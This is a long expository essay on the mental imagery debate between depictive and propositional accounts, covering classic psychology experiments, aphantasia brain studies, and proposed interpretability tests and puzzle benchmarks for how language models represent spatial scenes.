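Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker had devised the kind of task the depictive side needed. People saw a few dots, then an arrow in an otherwise blank field, and had to say whether the arrow pointed to where any of the dots had been. The instructions mentioned neither images nor movement, but response times still rose steadily with the distance from the arrow to the dot.

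Pinker, Choate and Finke (1984), in *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory*, extended the task. They told 45 students only that the experiment was about visual memory, and showed the arrow immediately, after two seconds or after ten seconds. Between 1.5 and 12 centimetres, each extra centimetre of distance added about 19 milliseconds to the average response time, with a correlation of 0.96. But when the arrow was right beside the dot, people were unusually slow and missed the dot 37 per cent of the time, against about 8 per cent at distances of 3 centimetres or more. Pinker and colleagues explain that a small error in remembering where a nearby dot was puts it outside the arrow's line, while the same error hardly matters for a distant dot.

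The researchers then described the experiment to 48 other students and asked them to guess the results. These students correctly guessed that times would rise with distance, but they did not foresee the slow responses at the shortest distance and wrongly expected errors to increase with distance. If the original participants had been acting out their expectations, their results should have looked more like these guesses.

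Pylyshyn replies that the researchers too had not foreseen the slow responses at short distances when they first ran the task. He attributes them to another mechanism, perhaps crowding of attention, so tacit knowledge would still explain the steady rise in response times with distance. But the arrow task gives people little reason to simulate a journey, since they are asked about direction and rewarded for answering quickly.

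He has another explanation for tasks in which people can see something while they imagine. They may attach the imagined objects to visible specks or corners and then shift their attention across the real surface, so the distances they scan are physical distances in the room. In an experiment with Jonathan Cohen, he asked people to imagine a hidden square moving smoothly through the dark. They judged its position better when visible dots marked the path, which suggests that they were calculating when it would reach each dot.

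Pinker and colleagues tried to exclude this kind of help. Sixteen students memorised three dots, closed their eyes, and heard each arrow described as a clock direction and two coordinates, such as "2 o'clock, 3, 7". Response times rose over the three longest of four distances, but responses were slower at the shortest distance than at the middle two. The researchers' explanation is the same as before and is reasonable, but a rise over three distances is weak support for such an important claim.

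Finke and Pinker had earlier found that when people knew far enough in advance where the arrow would appear, distance no longer affected how long they took to answer, apparently because they had already worked out the direction of each dot from that spot. This complicates the argument for both sides. It shows that people can answer such questions without scanning, but it might also explain the result of Pylyshyn's compass experiment, where participants knew one of the two places before they heard the other and might have prepared the directions. In that case, they could have had a depictive medium and not used it for this task.

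### The duck and the rabbit

A well-known drawing can be seen as a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other, because the duck's bill is also the rabbit's ears. If a mental image of the drawing is like the drawing itself, people who first saw one animal should be able to find the other by inspecting their image. If the image is instead a stored interpretation, someone who saw a duck should be unable to find the rabbit, because they stored only a duck.

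Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg tested whether people can reinterpret a mental image in *Can Mental Images Be Ambiguous?* (1985). In their first experiment, 15 people who had seen only one of the two animals in an ambiguous drawing formed an image of it and tried to find the other. None succeeded, even though the researchers had shown them other reversible figures and given them hints. They then drew the figure from memory, and all 15 found the second animal in their own drawing. They had evidently remembered enough of the shape, so they had failed earlier because they could not reinterpret the image.

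Slezak obtained a similar result with shapes that look like a different object when rotated 90 degrees. According to Pylyshyn, none of Slezak's participants recognised the new object in their mental image, but they recognised it when they drew the shape and turned the paper. Pylyshyn thinks the umbrella made from a D and a J was different because those shapes are familiar. A person who knows that an umbrella has a curved top and a central shaft can infer the answer.

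Later experiments weakened the claim that mental images cannot be reinterpreted at all. Mary Peterson and colleagues distinguished two kinds of reinterpretation. In the first, the animal's front becomes its back, as in the duck-rabbit, and people managed this with an image only after an explicit hint or a demonstration with another figure. In the second, the parts of a drawing take on new meanings, as when a snail becomes an elephant. Between 30 and 65 per cent of participants managed this second kind, compared with none in Chambers and Reisberg's study.

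Pylyshyn answers that these people weren't doing what people do when they look at a drawing. Reversals of drawings commonly swap the front and back, but reversals of images rarely do. People also gave many interpretations of their images that viewers of the drawing don't report, and counting only the usual interpretations halved the number who succeeded. He suspects that they were guessing from remembered parts, as people do with inkblots. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis maintain that people can reinterpret images if they have some way of coping with limited working memory, and that they can even break up the shapes into which vision had organised a figure.

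The argument also rests on other effects that occur in seeing but not in imagining. Two parallelograms drawn one above the other, with their matching corners joined, look like a transparent cube that flips back and forth, but someone who imagines the same lines from a description sees no flipping. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis answer that effects driven by input from the eyes should be missing from mental images. This restriction is sensible but fits badly with their use of the oblique effect, which Pylyshyn traces to the structure of the eye and its connections to the cortex.

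These experiments are more informative about interpretation than about format. A program could search a propositional list of strokes, like the one for the umbrella, as easily for a rabbit as for a duck. People might also struggle to reinterpret a depictive image that was already labelled "duck" and had its front marked. The failures are therefore evidence that people have limited access to the bare geometry of an image. They favour the kind of propositional image Pylyshyn had in mind, in which the parts are already identified as a bill and a head.

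### What a language-like format requires

Anyone who argues for a propositional format should also say what it would have to contain. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum do this in *The best game in town* (2023), which defends the idea that much of the mind uses a language of thought. They list six properties that tend to occur together, so finding several is evidence for the format even if one is missing. Three are particularly useful for distinguishing LEFT-OF(cup, book) from a grid.

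The first is that a propositional representation has separate constituents. "Cup" is a distinct part of LEFT-OF(cup, book), and replacing it with "spoon" leaves the rest unchanged. On the grid, the letter C stands for the cup, but its place also gives the cup's position, so the letter can't appear without specifying a position.

Roles must also be independent of what fills them. The system must use the same symbol for the cup whether the cup is on the left or the right, and the same role for being on the left whether the object is a cup or a spoon. A system that does this and can represent LEFT-OF(cup, book) can also represent LEFT-OF(book, cup). A system that had to learn "cup on the left" and "cup on the right" as two unrelated patterns would not meet this requirement, however accurately it answered.

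A representation has predicate-argument structure when one part, such as LEFT-OF, applies to the others and yields something true or false. The grid represents this relation only by the positions of the letters, with no mark that means "left of".

The remaining properties are logical operators such as "not" and "or", abstract content, and the capacity to take part in many kinds of inference. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that perception itself has language-like representations, including object files, the temporary records people use to track an object as it moves and changes. If they are right, evidence that imagining resembles seeing doesn't favour a depictive format.

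An image that cannot express "not" may still be propositional. A picture can't express that there are no red squares, only show squares that aren't red. Pylyshyn proposed in 1978 that mental images have this limitation too. But he also describes a formal symbolic notation with the same limitation, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque devised and calls "vivid". It can convey that there are no red squares only by representing a scene without any, and it needs two alternative representations to convey that the squares are "red or large". In exchange, drawing a conclusion requires little more than matching patterns. A list such as AT(cup, 2, 2) and AT(book, 6, 2) is vivid in this sense.

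### Doing without the experience

*Revisiting the Mental Imagery Debate*, an opinion letter, proposes reopening the dispute because of brain studies of aphantasia. Pylyshyn's null hypothesis easily explains why people with aphantasia do so well on imagery tasks: they reason with the same propositions as other people and lack only the accompanying experience. On a depictive account, they must either have images they are unaware of or have lost one kind of image and kept another.

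Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*, scanned the brains of 39 people, some with mental imagery and some without. In each trial, participants saw two pictures, then a number indicating which one to visualise, then a test picture. They had to decide whether the test picture was the same one they had been told to visualise; a different picture of the same object did not count. The two groups did not differ reliably in accuracy or speed, although a modest difference could go unnoticed in a sample of this size.

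To find out what the brain activity represented, Tian and colleagues then compared it with CLIP, an artificial network with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures. For each brain area, they checked whether objects with similar activity patterns also had similar encodings in the image encoder or in the text encoder. One area on the left side of the visual system matched the image encoder, and this match was linked to the experience of imagery. Several other areas, including the fusiform gyrus on both sides, matched the text encoder whether or not people had imagery.

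The study suggests that people can hold a picture in mind with more than one kind of content, and that only some of that content accompanies experience. It doesn't show that the second group of areas holds the propositional images Pylyshyn predicted. The method measures which objects an area responds to similarly, and an area might group cats with dogs in either a depictive or a propositional format.

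That counts against the simplest version of unconscious imagery, on which people with aphantasia have the same images as others but don't notice them. So do two earlier findings that Tian and colleagues describe. Researchers could tell from activity in the early visual cortex of people with aphantasia which natural sound they were hearing, such as a dog barking or traffic, but not which one they were trying to imagine. In a part of the left fusiform gyrus, their activity while trying to imagine objects resembled other people's but was less similar to activity during seeing. Unconscious images remain possible, but they would have to differ from conscious ones in more than awareness.

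The other possibility depends on a distinction between object imagery, which concerns shape, colour and texture, and spatial imagery, which concerns where things are. Kosslyn, Ganis and Thompson (2003) associate spatial images with the posterior parietal lobes, and images of shape with separate visual areas. Someone could then lose object imagery and still count the windows of a remembered house. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues found this pattern in 2021, when 61 people with aphantasia drew photographed rooms from memory. They drew fewer objects and used less colour than people with imagery, but placed the objects just as accurately.

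In a finding that may fit this, Tian and colleagues could tell from activity in the left parietal lobe which of six meaningless shapes a person was holding in mind. This worked equally well in both groups, though the result held only at a looser statistical threshold. Pylyshyn notes that blind people show virtually all the response-time effects of imagery experiments, and he infers that those effects may depend on a spatial ability rather than a visual one. He thinks this doesn't support the depictive view, but spatial images might themselves be depictive. Accurately placing a chair in a drawing is equally compatible with a depictive spatial image and a stored list of coordinates.

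The readings make different predictions. If people with aphantasia have unconscious depictive images, their early visual cortex should show the layout of what they are holding in mind, and both size and distance should affect their response times. If they have only spatial images, and these are depictive, distance should still affect their response times, but they should do badly on detailed questions about shape or shade that they had not already answered. On the propositional reading, their success should depend on which facts they have stored, and their response times should depend on how many steps of inference a question needs.

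Instructions to imagine scanning would spoil the comparison, because people with aphantasia see normally and so have the tacit knowledge to simulate a journey. The arrow task would be better, since its instructions never mention images or movement.

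## What would tell the two formats apart inside a network

Even the arrow task measures only people's answers and response times. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that no evidence of this kind can settle whether the format is depictive or propositional. Although he had defended propositional theories himself, he judged the usual arguments against depictive images invalid and the evidence for such images inconclusive. He argued that both problems arise because a theory of representation predicts nothing until someone specifies the processes that operate on the representation, and a suitable choice of processes can compensate for almost any difference in representation.

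### How one format can mimic another

Suppose a mind uses format R, and a process P changes one representation in R into another. Let f be a rule that recodes every representation in R as one in a different format, R′, and let f⁻¹ be the rule that turns it back. Then the process

P′ = f ∘ P ∘ f⁻¹

mimics P. It runs from right to left, converting a representation from R′ to R, applying P, and converting the result back to R′. Whenever P turns x into y, P′ turns f(x) into f(y). A system that encodes its inputs in R′ and responds to f(y) as the original responds to y will therefore behave identically. Its response times can match too, if each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the original. Anderson observed that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

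Anderson's argument requires the recoding to preserve every distinction, so that f⁻¹ can recover the original. A list of coordinates such as AT(cup, 2, 2) and AT(book, 6, 2) meets this condition, but LEFT-OF(cup, book) does not, because it omits the objects' exact positions. The argument therefore applies to complete propositional descriptions but not to those that leave out details.

A small grid shows how the mimicry works. Take an L that fills cells (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2), where the first number gives the row and the second the column. A quarter-turn clockwise moves the contents of cell (r, c) to cell (c, 4−r):

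```
before      after
X . .       X X X
X . .       X . .
X X .       . . .
```

A system with an array copies the contents of all nine cells to their new places. A system with a list holds only the four pairs of coordinates. It can follow Anderson's formula by filling in an array from the list, turning the array, and listing the filled cells again, which gives (1,3), (1,2), (1,1) and (2,1). It can also apply the rule directly to each pair and get the same answer without an array. Anderson stresses that the formula proves some mimic exists, and that a simpler one is often available.

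In Anderson's example, one set of propositions gives the lengths of the lines in the letter R and the angles between them, and another gives the direction of each key point from a fixed point on the letter. A process can rotate the letter by repeatedly adding a small amount to these directions, so larger rotations take more steps, as they do with an array. Anderson considers small changes to a number no more arbitrary than small rotations of a picture.

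### Timing, simplicity and efficiency

Kosslyn and colleagues dismissed the formal proof as uninteresting because it only complicates an existing theory by adding an operation and its inverse. That objection is fair to the proof but not to the shortcut. They asked why a propositional system should rotate the letter R at all. The letter's lengths and angles describe its shape at any orientation, so the system could compare those and ignore the rest. In an array, shape and orientation are inseparable, so a mismatch in orientation must be corrected before the shapes can be compared.

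This reply leaves out a detail of Anderson's list. An R and its mirror image have the same lengths and angles, and the experiments required telling the two apart, so the system has to use the directions. But the list doesn't explain why the system should adjust them in small steps when a single subtraction would do.

Kosslyn and colleagues also derived a prediction that distinguishes the two models. If each small turn moves every cell in a region of the array, large images should take longer to rotate, and the extra time should grow with the angle. In a list, the number of directions to adjust is the same for large and small letters. A defender of the list model could assume that each adjustment is slower for large letters, but the only reason to do so would be to fit the data. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected more generally that an account isn't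 equally credible just because someone can make it fit the same results.

Anderson accepted simplicity and efficiency as evidence, but he expected them to show only how many formats people have, not which ones. He pointed to Interlisp, a programming language whose designers added arrays and strings to the lists of the original Lisp. Lists could hold all the same information, but using them for everything was far slower. He found this a compelling reason to expect separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information, though he admitted that simplicity favours a single code.

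*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* considers the same problem for programs that produce identical behaviour, and concludes that only evidence about the states between input and output can favour one of them. With human participants, researchers mostly have to infer those states from the relative difficulty of different tasks. Anderson allowed for one exception, "decisive physiological data". He thought it would be unreasonable to go on doubting if someone opened a brain and found a grid of activity corresponding to the imagined object, but he did not expect anyone to find one.

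### What access to activations adds

Anyone who has a language model's weights can record and change all of its activations, so the evidence that Anderson thought unlikely for brains is routinely available for models. Suppose a researcher uses this access to disable cell (3,1) of the array and delete the third entry of the list. Both systems lose the corner of the L, so this scene doesn't distinguish them. The researcher then gives both damaged systems the turned L. The array holds it intact because the turned figure doesn't use cell (3,1), but the list again loses its third entry.

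Disabling a cell in the array erases whatever is at that place, whether it's the cup or the book. Deleting the cup's entry from the list erases the cup wherever it is and doesn't affect the book.

Researchers can also inspect the intermediate states. A system that follows Anderson's formula literally has to build the array before it can answer, so they would find a depictive image inside a supposedly propositional system. A system that takes the shortcut never builds the array. In a transformer, building it would also use up some of the fixed number of layers.

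A claim about internal format should pass both kinds of check. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes this requirement. Changing the network and then translating its state into the interpretation's terms must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the interpretation. For example, if activations hold an array, swapping the codes for two columns and then reading the array should give the same result as reading the array and then swapping the columns.

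Anderson's problem returns in the translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use translations of any complexity, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. They even obtained perfect matches with language models whose weights were random. The translation produced these matches, as f does in Anderson's formula. Restricting the translation to linear maps avoids the trivial result, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

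Their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the translation from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. A reasonable standard is to fit a simple translation on some scenes and test it on scenes with new combinations of objects and positions. This would exclude the worst cases, but a linear probe that recovers coordinates would still not show that the network uses a list, because the probe would work as easily on an array. For example, if a single cup activates one cell in a row of the array, multiplying each cell's activity by its column number and adding the results gives the cup's column.

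Getting a separate signal for each place from coordinates is harder, because no linear formula turns the column numbers 1, 2 and 3 into a signal that is on for column 2 and off for its neighbours. Evidence that each place has its own signal is therefore more informative than accurate coordinates, although later layers could compute such signals from a list of coordinates. If two accounts agree about every intermediate state and the effect of every intervention, they differ only in wording, a distinction Anderson called almost meaningless.

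### Similarity without resemblance

Many studies compare representations by their similarities instead of decoding them. The idea goes back to Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who in 1970 proposed "second-order isomorphism". This means that relations among a person's internal states match relations among the things those states represent. The state for a square has to be more like the state for a rectangle than the state for a star, but it need not be square itself.

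Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, show how far such a match can extend. They asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and to do the same with 100 captions describing them. When averaged over everyone, the distances in the two arrangements correlated at 0.781. Individual arrangements were much noisier, with an average correlation of only 0.161. In middle and higher visual areas, the two sets of judgements predicted other people's brain responses to the photographs about equally well.

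Simkova and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared representational format. "Format" seems too strong, because captions and photographs produced nearly the same similarities even though a caption has none of a photograph's layout. Matching similarities are good evidence only that two systems draw the same distinctions among scenes.

Similarities between representations can even suggest the wrong format. Suppose three scenes show a cup on a table, in column 2, 3 or 6 of the same row. If the cup's position is stored as coordinates, column 2 is closer to column 3 than to column 6. If the row is stored as an array with one active cell, any two scenes differ in exactly two cells, so all three are equally different from each other. The similarities between the coordinates match the distances on the table, even though the array is the depictive representation. These comparisons measure distances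 between representations of different scenes, not distances within one representation.

### Five tests

By itself, the claim that a format is propositional predicts no more than the claim that it is depictive. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) points out that the hypothesis of language-like representations is compatible with whatever neuroscience finds, as long as some neural representations are language-like. The tests below therefore pair each format with a process. The depictive process is the one Kosslyn describes, in which the system fills in a medium and inspects it. In the propositional process, the system stores statements about objects and relations and draws inferences from them. Coordinate lists are a harder case, and they are often the best rival explanation for a result that seems depictive.

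Each part of a depictive image represents part of the scene, so a model that holds such an image of a table should have activation directions that represent regions of the table. Removing the directions for one region should erase whatever is there, including half of a cup that straddles the region's boundary. If the model holds propositions instead, removing a direction should erase an object, property or relation, wherever the object is on the table.

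The intervention would repeat the damage experiment from the grid. Researchers would remove one direction at a time across many scenes in which the objects trade places, ask the model about every object, and check whether the errors follow the place or the object. The strongest alternative explanation for errors that follow the place, other than a depictive format, is a list organised by place. Deleting an entry such as IN(column 2, cup) from that list would also erase whatever is in column 2. The straddling cup helps to separate the two formats, because a list of whole objects has no entry for the left half of a cup.

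**Distances are preserved and used.** Every token passes through the same number of layers in a transformer, so processing a single token does not take longer when the represented distance is greater. Researchers can instead measure the model's error rate, the number of layers before a probe can decode the answer, and the number of tokens the model writes before answering. On the depictive view, all three should rise with distance if the model scans, while on the propositional view they should depend on the number of inferences.

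One could move the cup's code halfway from column 2 to column 6. If the format is depictive, the model should then treat the cup as standing in column 4 when it answers questions about the cup's position relative to any other object. If the columns have unrelated symbols, a halfway mixture has no meaning, and the answers should change abruptly or stop making sense. But a list of numerical coordinates should produce the same smooth change as a depictive image, so this test cannot distinguish the two.

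Disrupting the model's representation of empty space would distinguish the two formats better. Suppose the model has to judge whether an arrow in column 2 points at a dot in column 6, with nothing in between. If it scans an array, disabling the representation of column 4 should impair this judgement but not the same judgement about a dot in column 3. A coordinate list has no entry for an empty place, so it would have nothing to disable. Researchers would need to check that the change hadn't also damaged the representation of column 6. Finding no effect would be weaker evidence, because a model could use an array but skip the columns between the arrow and the dot.

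**A depictive image must specify details that a proposition can omit.** For the sentence "The cup is beside the book", the proposition BESIDE(cup, book) is complete without specifying left or right, but a depictive image has to put the cup somewhere, at some size and orientation. Researchers could train a probe on sentences that specify left or right and apply it to sentences that don't. On the depictive view, the probe should find a definite side before anyone asks about it, and that side should match the model's later answers. Reversing the side in the activations should also change answers about other objects, such as whether the cup is next to a lamp at the far left.

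A model could represent a definite side without constructing a scene. If writers usually name the left-hand object first, for example, it may learn to favour "left". The question about the lamp partly controls for this. A faint or missing side would not prove that the model left the matter open either, because an activation can contain the directions for "left" and "right" at half strength. Removing the "left" component should push the answers towards "right" if the activation contains such a mixture, and have no effect if it contains neither.

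Geoffrey Hinton proposed a stronger rival in a commentary published alongside the paper by Kosslyn and colleagues. In his account, people imagine scenes using structural descriptions, in which nodes stand for objects and their parts, and links give the spatial relations between them. The description also records each object's position relative to the viewer, so it has a definite viewpoint without an array. It also explains why people need to zoom in on small details. If each position contains a small error, the error matters more when two parts lie close together.

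Trying to change a figure's orientation without changing its shape could help distinguish Hinton's account from an array. In a structural description, such as Anderson's list for the letter R, a researcher can change the orientation values and leave the shape untouched. An array has no separate values for orientation, so rotating the figure means changing the same cells that hold its shape.

**The system can read off a pattern that the description did not contain.** The umbrella made from a D and a J is one example. Hinton makes a finer distinction by asking people to imagine two equilateral triangles of equal size, one upright and one upside down, with the tip of the second resting on the middle of the first one's base. The figure contains three parallelograms. People imagining it often find the small diamond in the centre but have much more trouble finding the two larger, slanted ones,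 which are easy to see in a drawing.

An array of the figure contains both the slanted parallelograms and the triangles, so a system that can search for patterns should find either. The bottom edge of each slanted parallelogram is half of a triangle's base. A description built from two triangles has no entry for half a base, so the system would have to cut up the triangles and recombine the pieces. The depictive view therefore predicts similar success however the instructions divide the figure, while the propositional view predicts success only when the pattern matches the division or can be derived from it in a few steps.

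A suitable intervention is to change the figure without changing the words. Researchers could describe the triangles, shift the position of one of them in the activations, and see whether the model reports the parallelograms in the new arrangement. They should use unfamiliar figures, because a model may remember a puzzle from its training text. Even then, the best rival explanation is that the model inferred the parallelograms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people gain new knowledge by inference as well as by observation, and a list of lines would be enough for this inference, as it was for the umbrella.

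Failure on such a task is also ambiguous. *A blind spot for large language models* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that a text-only model never encounters the shapes of letters. A model that cannot assemble a D and a J may lack information about how they look. A prompt that gives the positions of all the lines in the letters would show whether the failure comes from missing information or an unsuitable format.

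**Retrieval reuses the states produced by sight.** This test applies only to vision-language models, because text-only models have no such states. Reuse alone can't distinguish the two formats because, as Anderson observed, both sides say that imagining and seeing share a representation. They disagree about its layout. On the depictive view, a model that imagines a long horizontal bar should reproduce the codes for all the places that a seen bar would cover. On the propositional view, it should reproduce codes for "bar", "long" and "horizontal", which may be the same wherever the bar lies.

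Researchers could show the model pictures to find the directions in its activations that represent each place, then remove some of those directions while the model imagines a scene from text. If imagining reuses the layout from pictures, the model should make errors about the places whose directions were removed. Researchers should look for this layout in the activations of tokens that come after the pictures.

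The best rival explanation is that pictures and sentences share a vocabulary in the model. Training on captioned pictures could give it a single code for "left" that both a picture and a sentence activate. Positions without convenient names would be a better test, as would extended shapes, because one label cannot reproduce the area that a shape covers.

### Where a mind's-eye reading should fail

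To read activations as a mind's eye is to expect them to answer questions as a picture of the scene would. Each view implies that this will fail in particular places:

| What the researcher looks for | If the format is depictive | If the format is propositional |
|---|---|---|
| The side, in "a cup beside a book" | The reading returns a side that the text never gave | The reading finds no side until a question requires one |
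| "There is no cup on the table" | The reading finds a table without a cup, just as if the text had never mentioned cups | The reading can recover the denial itself |
| "A cup or a glass" | The reading finds one of them, or a blend | The reading can recover both options and the "or" |
| The left half of the cup | The reading should succeed | The reading fails unless the model has stored that half as a part |
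| A relation nobody stated | The reading should succeed once the model has placed both objects | The reading fails until the model has inferred the relation |
| A tiny detail in a large scene | The reading fails if the detail is too small for the medium | Size makes no difference if the detail is in the list |

Depictive images fail here when they contain too much or cannot express logical structure, while propositional representations fail when they leave something out. A coordinate list would blur the contrast in the first row, because it must also give a side, and in the fifth, because subtracting coordinates quickly gives the missing relation. The denial is the hardest row to interpret, because a model could hold a depictive image of the empty table and a separate proposition that records the denial. Defenders of depictive images have always allowed for both. Researchers would have to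 show that the denial was absent from the activations they were reading as an image.

### Codes that may fit neither format

One objection is that the question is badly posed, because activations are lists of continuous numbers, with neither discrete symbols nor a surface on which to lay anything out. On this view, "depictive" and "propositional" describe human artefacts, such as maps and sentences, and distributed vectors are a third kind of representation.

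The fact that activations are vectors doesn't show that they aren't depictive. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that researchers often think of internal states as vectors, whether they are recording from neurons or from an artificial network. The L on the grid is also a vector if someone writes its cells in order as 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, but it is still an array if the system's operations treat it as one, as in Kosslyn's simulation.

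McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe one way for a vector to have language-like structure. Simple addition won't do, because cup plus book gives the same total whichever object is on the left. Their method multiplies a vector for each object by a vector for its role before adding. Let cup be (1, 2), book (3, 1), left (1, 0) and right (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of the object's vector by every entry of the role's vector gives a small table for each pair, and adding the tables gives one for the whole scene:

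```
cup left, book right      book left, cup right
      1  3                      3  1
      2  1                      1  2
```

The two scenes now have different codes. To find what is on the left of the first scene, a system multiplies each row by (1, 0) and adds across it, which returns (1, 2), the code for the cup. With these role vectors, the cup's code is visible as a column. In a real network, the same structure could be spread across thousands of entries, with no pattern a human reader could recognise.

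McCoy and colleagues fitted codes of this kind to the activations of seven language models. Replacing the original activations with the fitted codes changed the models' behaviour little. They also edited sentence representations, for example so that "clever" described the lawyer instead of the doctor. These edits had the expected effect about 90 per cent of the time in the model they studied most closely. Because the fit was good but imperfect, they conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them.

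The results from McCoy and colleagues are considerable evidence that vectors can be propositional. They are weaker evidence about mental images, since the tasks came from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, where symbols were already the natural guess. The method also doesn't rule out a depictive format, because a grid is also a sum of objects multiplied by roles if the roles are places on a table. If neighbouring places have similar vectors, a query about column 3 also returns a trace of a cup in column 2, as in a blurred picture, whereas if the vectors are unrelated, each place is only a label. McCoy and colleagues tested separate, unordered roles, though they note that the mathematics also allows continuous ones.

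The claim that vectors fit neither format can be tested if it predicts a distinct pattern. For example, a model might answer spatial questions reliably even though every successful intervention disturbed some places and some objects, and no simple translation carried over to new scenes. Layers might also differ, with early ones coding a scene place by place and later ones object by object. The model would then be using both formats, and a researcher who averaged over its layers could easily mistake the mixture for a third format.

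## Language models on a task designed to need a mental image

The umbrella puzzle, which combines a D and a J, tests whether someone can find a pattern in a mental image when the instructions never mention that pattern. Both the instructions and the answer are words, so a language model can attempt the same puzzle. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave models this puzzle and 59 others, and the best models outscored people. They take the result as evidence that propositional reasoning can solve tasks that psychologists had thought required depictive images.

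### Sixty figures to assemble

Twelve of the puzzles come from the 1989 experiment, and McCarty and Morales wrote the other 48. In one of the new ones, the solver imagines two lowercase o's side by side, presses them together until they touch, centres a third o on top, and attaches a lowercase v to the bottom. The result could be seen as balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream. In another puzzle, the solver makes a computer mouse from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D. The old puzzles may have been in the models' training text, though the new ones are unlikely to have been. No model solved all of the old puzzles.

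A hundred people each listened to recordings of 15 randomly chosen puzzles and answered without drawing. The models received all 60 puzzles as text. Since a puzzle can have several reasonable answers, 376 other people rated how well each distinct answer described a picture of the intended figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to answers that merely repeated the instructions, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d. McCarty and Morales, who knew the intended answers, therefore rated every answer too, and their ratings make up half of each score.

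| Who answered | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| People | 2.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Google makes Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI makes GPT-5 and o3, and the two Qwen models have weights that anyone can download. McCarty and Morales made 18 comparisons with people, so they lowered their threshold for significance to .0028. GPT-5 (p = .0004) and Gemini 3 Pro (p < .0001) meet this threshold. o3 (p = .0067) does not, although McCarty and Morales count it among the models that beat people.

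People answered "I don't know" or similar 54 times, while the models always offered a guess. This hardly affects the comparison, because even if each of those answers had scored 1, leaving them out would raise the human average only to about 2.92. The best two models do seem to have outscored people. Both date from 2025, so current models probably do better.

### From a high score to a propositional format

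McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for how models solve the puzzles. A model that never trained on images might use propositional reasoning alone, drawing on what it learned from text about how things look. A model that did train on images might still reason propositionally, but with what they call "visio-linguistic priors", visual knowledge that training had turned into a language-like form. Or a model might form depictive images. They lean towards the propositional explanations, because the models receive no pixels while solving the puzzles, do better when they write more reasoning, and do no better when they generate pictures.

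None of the models they tested is a successful example of pure propositional reasoning, as they define it. The models that beat people all accept images as input, so their training included pictures. Qwen 3, which handles only text, scored lowest of all, and no model with downloadable weights reached the human average. Training on images may not explain why the successful models did better, since they are also stronger in many other ways. Qwen 3 VL, the vision version of Qwen 3, is a closer comparison. It scored higher than Qwen 3, but not significantly (p = .109). However, with only 60 puzzles and both models near the bottom of the scale, the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit of training on images.

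Interventions give better evidence that training on images matters. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a direction in activation space by calculating the average difference between a model's representations of text and of images. They then removed that direction while the model worked on problems stated only in words. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images together, accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on following written directions around a grid but rose by 5.6 points on evaluating logical expressions. Removing the direction also worsened performance on verbal versions of mental rotation and paper folding.

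A comparable text-only model, LLaMA-7B, lost only 2 points on the directions task when Zhang and colleagues removed the same direction. But the text-only Qwen models already showed a similar dependence, which training on images strengthened. This could help explain why the two Qwen models scored so similarly on the letter puzzles. The experiment supports the idea that visual training shapes reasoning about space even when no picture is present. It doesn't show that the resulting knowledge is language-like, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately take no position on its format.

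The effect of written reasoning is also ambiguous. GPT-5 scored 2.04 with minimal reasoning, 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high. A model that writes at length can describe a figure stroke by stroke, record where each stroke ends, and refer back to what it wrote. The figure would then be in the text, so no single activation would have to hold all of it. Such notes are propositional, but they are more like writing on paper than a mental image. They also make the comparison with people less fair, since the people had to work without drawing.

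Longer reasoning would also help a model that used depictive images, because it would need later tokens to build a new image after each rotation or addition. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by replacing the written reasoning with an equal number of meaningless tokens. If the score stayed the same, the benefit would not come from the words themselves.

When o3 had to generate an image at each step, its score fell significantly, from 3.13 to 2.77. A separate model, GPT-image-1, produced those images, so its mistakes are not evidence about o3's activations. McCarty and Morales also argue that depictive imagery would require a model to be good at generating images with several parts, which current models are not. But a model could keep track of a layout without being able to draw it.

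The paper also cites as support a participant who reported no imagery and came fifth among the hundred people. Each person saw a different selection of puzzles, so luck may have affected the rankings. The seven people with the most vivid imagery ranged from 18th to 94th. These results suggest that the task doesn't require vivid experience, but people's reports of their experience don't reveal the format they use.

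A seminar abstract from CFCUL, a philosophy of science centre in Lisbon, similarly proposes that transformers vindicate Pylyshyn's side, because they can outperform networks with built-in visual structure at classifying images. Neither conclusion follows, because an architecture developed for language need not use a language-like format. McCarty and Morales did not examine activations, and they acknowledge that models might extract spatial relations from text and rely on something like human spatial imagery, which would reopen the question of format.

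### Latent visual tokens

If models lack useful images, researchers can try to supply them. *Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Mirage that produces a few "latent visual tokens" between stretches of text. Other models can send information from the top layer back to the first only by writing words, but Mirage can use the top-layer activation itself as the next input.

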